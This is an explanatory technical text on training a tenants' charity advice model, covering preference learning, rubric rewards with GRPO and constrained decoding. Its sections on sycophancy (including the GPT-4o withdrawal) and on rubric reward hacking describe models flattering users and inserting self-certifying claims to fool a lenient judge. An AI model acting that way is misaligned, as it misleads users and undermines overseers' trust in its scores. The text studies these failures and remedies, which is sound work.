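In the reweighting formula, each answer's new probability is a multiple of its old one, so no reward can produce an answer that the starting model never writes. Suppose the model explains the key exception correctly once in a million drafts. With β at 0.5 and a reward advantage of 1, ideal training would raise that to about seven in a million. Actual training might not achieve even that increase, because an algorithm that scores the model's own drafts can reward the explanation only if one of them contains it.

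The formula describes ideal training. Real training changes weights that affect many answers, so a model can learn a general habit from examples. If lawyers keep preferring drafts that ask about keys, the model may ask about keys in letters unlike any the lawyers judged. It could also learn the wrong lesson, such as a preference for later dates, just as it could from a correction without a reason. Edits can teach more than choices between drafts because a lawyer can type a sentence the model would never have written.

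Choices also do not show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 across the three types, and medium ones have 1.00. Yet a medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with a long or a short one, so DPO ranks it first. Similarly, a vague hint at legal action might win the most comparisons while satisfying neither of the lawyers who disagreed about threatening a tribunal claim.

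The ranking can even depend on which answers people compare. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data would not fix this. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous choices, which is another reason for the charity to store each judgement with the judge's name.

Finally, raters can reward only what they notice. If they all miss the key exception, the reward model will learn their mistake and apply it to every draft.

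### Why optimisation makes small biases larger

A small bias among raters can make a model much more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose a tenant wrongly writes that her landlord is already late, and the starting model agrees with her in 20% of drafts. Raters choose the agreeing draft over the correcting one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1 under the Bradley-Terry model. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.1 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.7, so the trained model agrees in about 40% of drafts.

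*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general condition. Training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r ÷ β) than correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can be enough. The effect is largest when the starting model is undecided, because a model that almost never agrees with a false claim has little agreement to amplify.

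They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Rewards learned from people favoured correcting the user on most questions, and there the model agreed less often as it had more answers to choose from. On the sizeable minority of questions where agreement scored higher, it agreed more often. The agreeing answers were written on request, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary users would meet the problem.

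### Over-optimisation

Even without a consistent bias, a reward model contains errors, and training tends to find them. The reward then keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. A second reward model learned from the gold model's choices, and the language model trained against this imperfect copy. The true gain, as the gold model scored it, followed a simple curve:

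gain = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4, and further training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

The study also weakens the case for the drift penalty. For the same amount of drift, the penalty raised the language model's score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably improve its gold score. So the penalty can limit how far a model drifts, but there is little sign that it makes the drift safer.

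DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Length was one of the features the models exploited. Correcting for it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

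More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The best achievable gain rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong. A curve in log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowdown.

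Aouad and colleagues conclude that training on a reward resembles choosing the best of a set of existing answers. Their theory supports this, but their experiments do not test it independently, because they never trained the language model and only selected or reweighted answers it had already generated.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI's release of a flattering model in April 2025 is the best-known case of these problems outside the laboratory. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

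The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

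Before release, the updated model scored well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the users' response. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which training had already pushed the model to earn, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model was better.

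OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the case does not prove that thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery. It does fit the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues later described, and it shows that user satisfaction is not enough to establish that a model is ready.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to have experts judge the model during training, on letters that weren't used to train it. The lawyers could compare its drafts with the starting model's at several points and keep the version that wins most often, even if later versions have higher rewards. With 100 comparisons, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. The letters should include some in which the tenant states a wrong deadline.

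OpenAI took a similar approach to its releases. It said it would test for sycophancy before launch and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. These measures address the failures OpenAI described, but it published its account within days of the withdrawal and reported no results from them.

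Another approach, proposed by Shapira and colleagues, is to reduce the reward for answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example of the tenant whose landlord was not yet late, a penalty of 0.1 would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that this method prevents the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they did not test the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy when a system picked the highest-scoring of several answers.

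The penalty needs a detector of agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors as well. The penalty also has to apply only when the user is wrong, or it would push the model to contradict tenants who are right. The charity's lawyers could mark the letters with mistaken deadlines, but training a general assistant would require identifying which of its users' beliefs are false.

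Developers can also train several reward models and trust a high score only if the models' scores agree, or lower an answer's score when it is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, though according to the title of one of those studies, they "do not eliminate" it. Reward models that learned from the same raters will tend to miss the same flaws that those raters miss.

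Better judgements would address the cause. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share the misconception in the question. Nobody has yet confirmed this, but it is a good reason not to train the charity's model on tenants' ratings alone. InstructGPT's developers could also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers and training a new reward model on them. The charity could do the same by asking the lawyers to judge the drafts that now score highest, where a fault in the reward is most likely to show.

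## Training on criteria written by experts

A reward model can learn from the lawyers' choices, but nobody can read it to find out why one draft scored higher than another. If the charity uses the lawyers' rubric as the reward instead, a lawyer can see which criteria a low-scoring draft failed, and can correct a fault in the reward by rewriting a line of the rubric.

### From verdicts to an update

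Training on a rubric repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several drafts in reply to the same letter.
2. An LLM judge decides whether each draft meets each criterion.
3. A program adds up each draft's points and divides by the maximum, which gives the reward.
4. The training algorithm raises the probability of drafts that beat their group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

The usual algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a draft only with others written in reply to the same letter. It converts each reward into an advantage:

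advantage = (draft's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The charity's first rubric gave 5 points for the 14-day rule and 3 for saying what to do next, and took off 4 for a wrong exception. Suppose the model writes these four drafts:

| What the draft contains | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and what to do next | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| The rule and a wrong exception | 0.125 | −1.26 |
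| Only what to do next | 0.375 | −0.48 |
| Only the rule | 0.625 | 0.29 |

The mean is 0.531 and the standard deviation is 0.323, so the first advantage is (1.0 − 0.531) ÷ 0.323 = 1.45. Every token in a draft shares its advantage, so the second draft lowers the probability of its correct statement of the rule as well as its wrong exception. The first and fourth drafts also state the rule and have positive advantages, so they push the rule's probability back up. To keep a single update from going too far, GRPO usually stops rewarding changes beyond a set limit. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports an experiment with eight answers per prompt and a limit of a 20% change in a token's probability. GRPO usually also penalizes drift from the starting model.

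The first rubric had no criterion for the key exception, so the highest-scoring draft may leave it out, and training then reinforces the omission.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every draft gets the same reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens with a pass/fail reward. If each of G drafts passes with probability p, the chance that all pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight drafts and a pass rate of 10%, this chance is 43%. A rubric gives partial credit, so it can usually still rank the drafts that fail.

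Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward, though. Four drafts with rewards of 0.60, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.61 get advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, so a judge's error on one minor criterion can change the model about as much as a serious mistake would. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known test of the idea in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They used about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, each with its own rubric. Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

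The researchers tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted score. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, they trained other models using ratings given without a rubric, ratings based on a reference answer, or the same four generic criteria for every question.

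The single rating with a rubric worked best. It beat ratings without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 25% to about 33% would count as 31%. The single rating was only slightly better than comparison with a reference answer. The generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may reflect biases in its grading. This concern applies less to the GPQA-Diamond result because each question has a known correct option.

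Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret. The charity should probably accept a slightly weaker reward and check each criterion separately, because a lawyer can't tell from a single rating of 6 whether the date was wrong.

### Who wrote the criteria

In the main experiment, language models wrote the rubrics instead of experts. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the scientific ones, working from reference answers in existing datasets. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, the reference answer gives about 150 milliequivalents, so the rubric makes that figure an essential criterion. If a reference answer is wrong, training rewards answers that repeat the mistake.

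In a smaller experiment to measure what experts add, the researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had written criteria, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
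| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Expert input raised the score by about three or four points here. The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is probably noise, since the kind of rubric used in the last row led to a score of 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons. Using a better model to write the rubrics also closed part of the gap. Rubrics written by GPT-4o without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%.

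Expert knowledge therefore helped about as much when given as a reference answer as when given as criteria. Models trained to imitate expert answers scored lowest, but the test favours models trained to meet a rubric. This suggests that the charity's lawyers could write good replies to old letters and let a model draft criteria from those replies, which would have to include late keys.

A good answer is less useful for writing penalties, because it doesn't show how other answers go wrong. Removing the penalties from the model-written rubrics left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models struggle to anticipate the mistakes that matter, but the wording of the penalties may also have contributed. One printed penalty applies if an answer "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidosis too quickly. The separate-criteria method gave credit for every penalty criterion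 an answer met, on the assumption that each described good behaviour. If the penalty about risks was used unchanged, an answer would have earned credit for leaving out the warning.

### Turning a hundred judgements into a reward

Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, wanted to train a model with very little expert time. Their model rewrites a user's question so that a search finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria:

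- keeping the meaning of the question (0.35)
- naming the important people, numbers or dates (0.25)
- adding specific search terms (0.25)
- producing one clean line of text (0.15).

Before training, the researchers compared the judge's scores with held-out expert grades. The final reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found a passage containing the answer. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and tested it on 9,000 questions.

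| Method | Answer found in top three passages |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on pass/fail search results | 68.0% |
| Trained on graded search results | 71.9% |
| Trained on graded search results and the expert rubric | 74.0% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 6% from the rubric is measured against methods that made the search worse than using the original question. Compared with the original question, the gain is 2.1 percentage points. Two judges not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher with the rubric (0.755 out of 1) than without it (0.743).

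The pass/fail reward distinguished between the rewrites in only 6.5% of groups, compared with about 44% for the full reward. Every rewrite failed in only about 18% of groups, so in most of the groups where pass/fail made no distinction, every rewrite must have passed. Bansal and colleagues emphasize hard questions on which every attempt fails, but partial credit can also help a model that already passes, by distinguishing a good result from an adequate one.

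The experiment used public general-knowledge questions rather than financial documents, where the experts' knowledge would have been needed more. It also didn't test a rubric written by a model alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the experts rather than from having a rubric at all.

### Reusing physicians' criteria

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, so a new question needs a new rubric. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to make the physicians' work reusable. They took the criteria for tasks involving health data, such as summarising laboratory results, and grouped those with similar meanings. After correcting the groups by hand, they wrote 29 general criteria. One penalises inventing any clinical information, which covers earlier criteria against inventing patient details and test results.

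For each question, a language model rates how relevant each of the 29 criteria is, and only the relevant ones count, about 11 or 12 on average. An answer gains a point for each good feature and loses one for each bad feature. Yang and colleagues graded the trained models with the physicians' original rubrics, to avoid testing the method with its own criteria. Models trained on the reusable criteria scored about as well as those trained on the original rubrics, and better than those trained on criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for each question. The advantage over GPT-4.1's criteria also held on a Chinese benchmark of clinical safety.

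Selecting the relevant criteria raised scores substantially. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.051 on the health data tasks with all 29 criteria and 0.345 with only the selected ones. GPT-5, which received the criteria only in its prompt, improved from 0.486 to 0.597 with selection.

The researchers trained each version only once, and the models also saw the criteria in their prompts during training, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement. The reward also weights every criterion equally, so inventing a test result lowers it no more than a formatting error does.

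A general criterion also makes the judge's task harder. A judge can apply "Gives 24 March as the deadline" just by reading the letter. It has to find two dates and do the calculation to apply "Counts 14 days from the landlord's receipt of the last key, if any tenant kept one". The charity could write the general criterion once and use its date script to fill in the correct date for each letter.

### Which criteria should count most

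Experts set weights according to importance, but an important criterion teaches the model nothing when every draft in a group meets it. Several methods therefore adjust the weights during training. *RuACT* (2026) tests a simple one, based on an earlier method called POW3R, that multiplies a criterion's weight by:

1 + 4η × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of drafts in the group that do well on the criterion, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. With η at 1, a criterion's weight doubles if four of eight drafts do well on it and doesn't change if all or none do.

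This can reverse the lawyers' priorities. Suppose four of eight drafts say what to do next, and one contains a wrong exception. The weight for the next step rises from 3 to 6, while the penalty for the exception rises only from 4 to 5.75. The harmful mistake then counts for less than the missing advice because it is rarer. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses this by sorting criteria into classes, from "nice to have" to things an answer must never do. It shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing, but limits the shift so that the rubric's priorities still hold.

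*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the experts' points with a method from exam design. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With b = 1 and a = 2, an answer of quality 1 has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and one of quality 1.5 has an 84% chance. The reward is the value of z that best fits all of an answer's verdicts together with a mild assumption that extreme values are rare.

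With the model Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, averaged across four datasets. On the hardest criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The method can also choose the most informative criteria to check. When the judge checked only half of the criteria, the trained model came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full checking. Each condition had only one training run.

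The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. But a deadline and a polite tone may be largely unrelated, and if most criteria concern clarity and tone, the deadline may look like a poor indicator of quality. The lawyers' higher weight for the deadline would have kept it from being discounted. Yazdani and colleagues measured success mainly by the share of criteria met, which doesn't show whether the most important ones were met less often.

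Changing a criterion's weight also doesn't help when no draft meets the criterion. If all eight drafts omit the key exception, raising the weight of that criterion lowers every reward in the same proportion and leaves the advantages unchanged.

### Training without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) offers a way round this problem. The researchers noticed that models do much better when they can read the rubric before answering. Qwen-2.5-7B met 33% of a medical rubric, by weight, without seeing it, and 78% with the rubric in its prompt. The method uses two copies of the model. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, sees the question and the rubric, and computes probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the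 teacher's.

In the charity's case, the rubric given to the teacher included the key exception, so the student could learn it even if none of its own drafts had mentioned it.

Across four models, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. The differences are so small that the researchers call the result a tie. But self-distillation needed no calls to the judge, while GRPO needed about a million for 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers per question and five passes through the data. GRPO's answers also grew much longer with the two older models.

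The student keeps only part of the gain from seeing the rubric. Self-distillation raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 11.9 points, whereas putting the rubric in its prompt had raised it by 45. On HealthBench, the model gained 9.4 points with GRPO and 6.6 with self-distillation. With a stronger judge, GRPO also did better than self-distillation in some settings. If the charity can put its criteria in the prompt every time, it should try that before training a model.

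### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

Suppose the lawyers add the missing criterion, so the rubric now rewards a letter for stating the 14-day rule, stating the exception for tenants who kept a key, and saying what to do next. After some training, the model writes, "Your landlord must return the deposit within 14 days of the end of the tenancy, or within 14 days of getting the last key back if you kept one. Write to him and ask for it."

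The letter meets all three criteria and gets full marks, but the tenant still doesn't know her deadline. The judge applied the criteria correctly, but the lawyers hadn't included one for applying the two rules, because they assumed that anyone who stated both would also apply them.

A model can also exploit the judge's errors. It might add "This letter takes full account of when your landlord received the keys", and a lenient judge might accept the claim as proof. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists trust in such self-certification among judges' biases, along with a preference for long or flattering answers. The paper models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as an increase in bias caused by training.

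Better judges correct only some of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports medical and science experiments in which gains under weak judges did not carry over to a panel of stronger models. Stronger judges reduced exploitation and made the answers more complete, but the answers also became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. When the panel graded without a rubric, it rated their overall quality lower than before. Most rubrics reward an answer for including things, so a model can raise its score by including more. The panel's models may share some of the judges' blind spots, and each set-up had only one training run.

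### A score that rose and then fell

A small training run by Rao and Callison-Burch shows how hard it can be to diagnose a failure. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts with complex instructions and kept 81 for validation. Experts had written about seven criteria for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the model's responses against them. Training made five passes through the prompts, and the judging cost about $12.

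| Stage | Training score | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0.774 | 0.756 (before training) |
| Third pass | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| Fifth pass | 0.698 | 0.629 |

By the fifth pass, the model was worse than when it started. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this well, because a model that had memorised its training prompts would keep improving on them while its validation score fell, and here both scores fell. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as another kind of overfitting, to one fixed rubric. That should also have kept the training score high, because a model that exploits a judge gets high scores from it, but Gemini, the judge in this run, gave lower scores.

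The late decline looks more like training becoming unstable. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are, fell from 1.0 to 0.3. Average answer length fell from 1,158 tokens in the first pass to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth. One possible cause is that the drafts in each group became so alike that GRPO magnified the judge's random errors, but nobody has tested this. Measured drift from the starting model stayed below 0.003 throughout, so a limit on drift might not have given warning.

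The earlier rise could still include some exploitation. Rao and Callison-Burch had the starting model and the best version answer the validation prompts again, and a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the new answers. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. Both the answers and the judge had changed, so it is unclear which change reduced the gain. The original gain was probably an overestimate anyway, because the researchers had picked the best of ten versions using the same 81 prompts. Grading the same answers with both judges would have separated the effect of the judge from that of the new answers.

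### Checks during training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes using a second judge throughout a training run. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the same answers, on kinds of task not included in training. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter. If the gap widens during training, the model is probably learning to get high scores from the training judge in particular. The researchers also track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Tracking these disagreements would show the charity which criteria to rewrite.

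A second judge applying the same rubric would also give full marks to a letter that states both rules but gives no date. To catch such letters, the lawyers can leave some criteria out of the reward and use them only for testing. "Gives the tenant one date" would be a good choice. If scores on the training criteria rise while the score on this one falls, the model is learning to match the rubric's wording, and its letters are becoming less useful to the tenant. Once the lawyers move a held-out criterion into the reward, they need a new one for testing.

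Held-out criteria cover only problems somebody has thought of, so the lawyers also need to read some of the model's replies without the rubric and say whether they would send them. In a hypothetical example, they read its replies to the same 50 letters at three points in training.

| Training step | Full marks from the judge | Letters the lawyers would send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 45 | 30 |
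| 200 | 49 | 24 |

At step 100, the model is already exploiting the rubric, because at least 15 letters with full marks aren't fit to send, but it is also much more useful than at the start. At step 200, the score is higher but the letters are worse. The charity should keep the version from step 100, find out what was wrong with those letters, and revise the rubric before training again. It should also confirm the choice on new letters, since a difference of six out of 50 could be chance.

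A program can replace the judge for checking the deadline in training, as it can in grading, so confident wording can't raise the reward for that check. But the program has to be able to find the deadline in the draft.

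## Restricting the form of the answer

A program can find the deadline in a draft more easily if the deadline always has its own labelled field. Developers call an answer in a prescribed form "structured output". The charity's lawyers could use it to make sure every reply includes the deadline and the next step. But a fixed form will suit some tenants' letters badly, and researchers disagree about whether filling one in makes a model reason worse.

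### From a request to a fixed choice

The charity could restrict its model's replies in five ways, listed here from loosest to strictest.

| Restriction | What the model would produce | What the lawyers control |
|---|---|---|
| Requested format | A letter, after an instruction to put the deadline on the first line | The instruction, which the model may not follow |
| Template with free fields | Any text it likes under "Your deadline", "Why" and "What to do next" | Which parts appear, and in what order |
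| Schema with permitted values | A date, and a reason for it picked from a list | The fields and the values each one accepts |
| Quotation from approved text | A passage copied from the lawyers' guidance | The wording, but not which passage the model picks |
| Choice among approved answers | One of 12 finished letters | Everything except the choice |

A model asked in the prompt for a particular format can nearly follow it and still produce something a program can't read. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer school maths problems in JSON, a common data format that puts each field's name next to its value. The model got 95.7% of the problems right, but none of its answers were valid JSON, because it wrapped each one in the markers that make text display as code. The researchers then rewrote the prompt with their company's own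 tool, and 95.2% of the answers were both right and valid. A few lines of software that removed the markers might have worked almost as well.

If a program prints the headings and the model only fills the gaps, a template guarantees that the answer includes each part. The text under "What to do next" may still fail to give the tenant any steps to take.

A schema goes further by defining what each field may contain. For the reason behind a deadline, the lawyers could use the same three values as for exact match, such as "count from last key". They also need a fourth value, such as "pass to a lawyer", or the model will have to assign one of the other three to an unusual case.

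The safest way to handle quotations is to have the model return only a passage's number and have a program insert the text. The model then can't misquote the lawyers, but it can still leave out the key exception.

A model that must choose from a list of approved answers is doing classification. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constrained Decoding* with four small models that labeled film reviews as positive or negative. When software allowed only those two words, accuracy was 82% to 95%, almost exactly the same as without the restriction. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the prompt still specified "Positive" or "Negative" but the software allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". The charity's instructions should therefore use the same names for the approved answers that the software accepts.

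### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding enforces a form by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break it. Software translates the schema into rules about which tokens may come next. Once the model reaches the field for the deadline's basis, for example, only tokens that begin one of the permitted values remain available. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

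new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of the permitted tokens

The answer will always have the right form, unless it reaches the length limit before it is complete. But masking can change which valid answer the model gives.

Suppose an answer consists of an opening and an ending. The model picks opening A with a probability of 0.9 and opening B with a probability of 0.1. The form allows both openings, but only one ending after each. The model picks the valid ending with a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The two valid answers are therefore equally likely, each with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

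| Text | No masking | Discard invalid texts and try again | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with a valid ending | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| A with an invalid ending | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| B with a valid ending | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B with an invalid ending | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Both openings can lead to a valid text, so the mask allows both at the first step, and the model still picks A nine times out of ten. At the second step, the mask removes the invalid endings, so A always gets a valid one. The result is a 90/10 split instead of 50/50, because masking doesn't correct for how rarely A would otherwise lead to a valid text.

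Masking divides a text's original probability by the permitted share at each step. The text that starts with A gets 0.09 ÷ (1 × 0.1) = 0.90, and the one that starts with B gets 0.09 ÷ (1 × 0.9) = 0.10. Masking therefore most increases the probability of texts where the model was least likely to follow the form.

Discarding invalid texts and sampling again preserves the relative probabilities of the valid ones, but here it would take about 5.6 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.18) to get a valid text. A long form could take thousands of attempts, so developers use masking instead.

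Masking works especially badly if the prompt doesn't mention the required form. Galeone and colleagues enforced JSON this way on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models had solved 77% to 85% of the problems in free text. With masking, the share of answers that were both right and valid was 52% for Llama 3.1, 33% for Qwen 2.5 and 15% for Gemma 2.

### What a format costs

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a prescribed format. Much of the later research blamed masking, but the original experiments also had faults. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that some prompts told models to pick one of "four" options and then listed seven, and that some worked examples were unrelated to the task.

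In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, then in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For each format, they compared answers with and without masking, and the prompt requested the format both times. They accepted correct answers even if the format was broken.

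The first six models in the table are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The other four are available only through their developers' services.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
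| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt caused most of the loss in accuracy. Their average accuracy fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt specified a format, and to 55.7% when masking enforced it. Masking lowered accuracy only slightly further but made far more answers usable, raising the share in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. However, it almost doubled the loss in accuracy for OLMo 3 7B, while slightly reducing it for Nemotron.

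Three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when a format was requested in the prompt but not enforced. A format evidently doesn't have to make a model less accurate, although nobody outside the companies knows how they achieved this. All four closed models were small or fast versions, so the results are limited evidence about the companies' strongest models.

GPT-5.4 nano's results show why a team should test the exact combination of model and output format it plans to use. With enforced JSON, the model's accuracy stayed within about four points of its free-text score on every task. With enforced XML, its maths accuracy fell by 59.4 points. It often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." On one prompt, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect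 that OpenAI had trained the newer model for JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other enforced formats.

Part of the reason the open-weight models lose accuracy may be that they show less working when they fill in a form. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of the pairs. Answers that were right in free text were most likely to turn wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. This is only a correlation, and each answer was a single random sample, so some would have changed even if the model had answered in free text again.

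A format can also make writing worse. In a separate test with five models, asking for LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, lowered an LLM judge's scores for writing quality by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100. The scores barely changed when the researchers removed the markup before grading, so the judge wasn't just reacting to how it looked. LaTeX is much more intrusive than a form with a few fields, but the charity still has reason to compare the letters themselves as well as the deadlines.

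### Whether masking does harm

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), Reddy, Walker and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion weights on 500 competition maths problems. Describing the format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. They attribute the drop from masking to the mechanism in the two-step example. If a model would naturally begin with "The answer is", the opening brace that JSON requires has a very low probability, and forcing a series of such unlikely tokens can push the model towards a worse answer. The two teams used different models, prompts and formats, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

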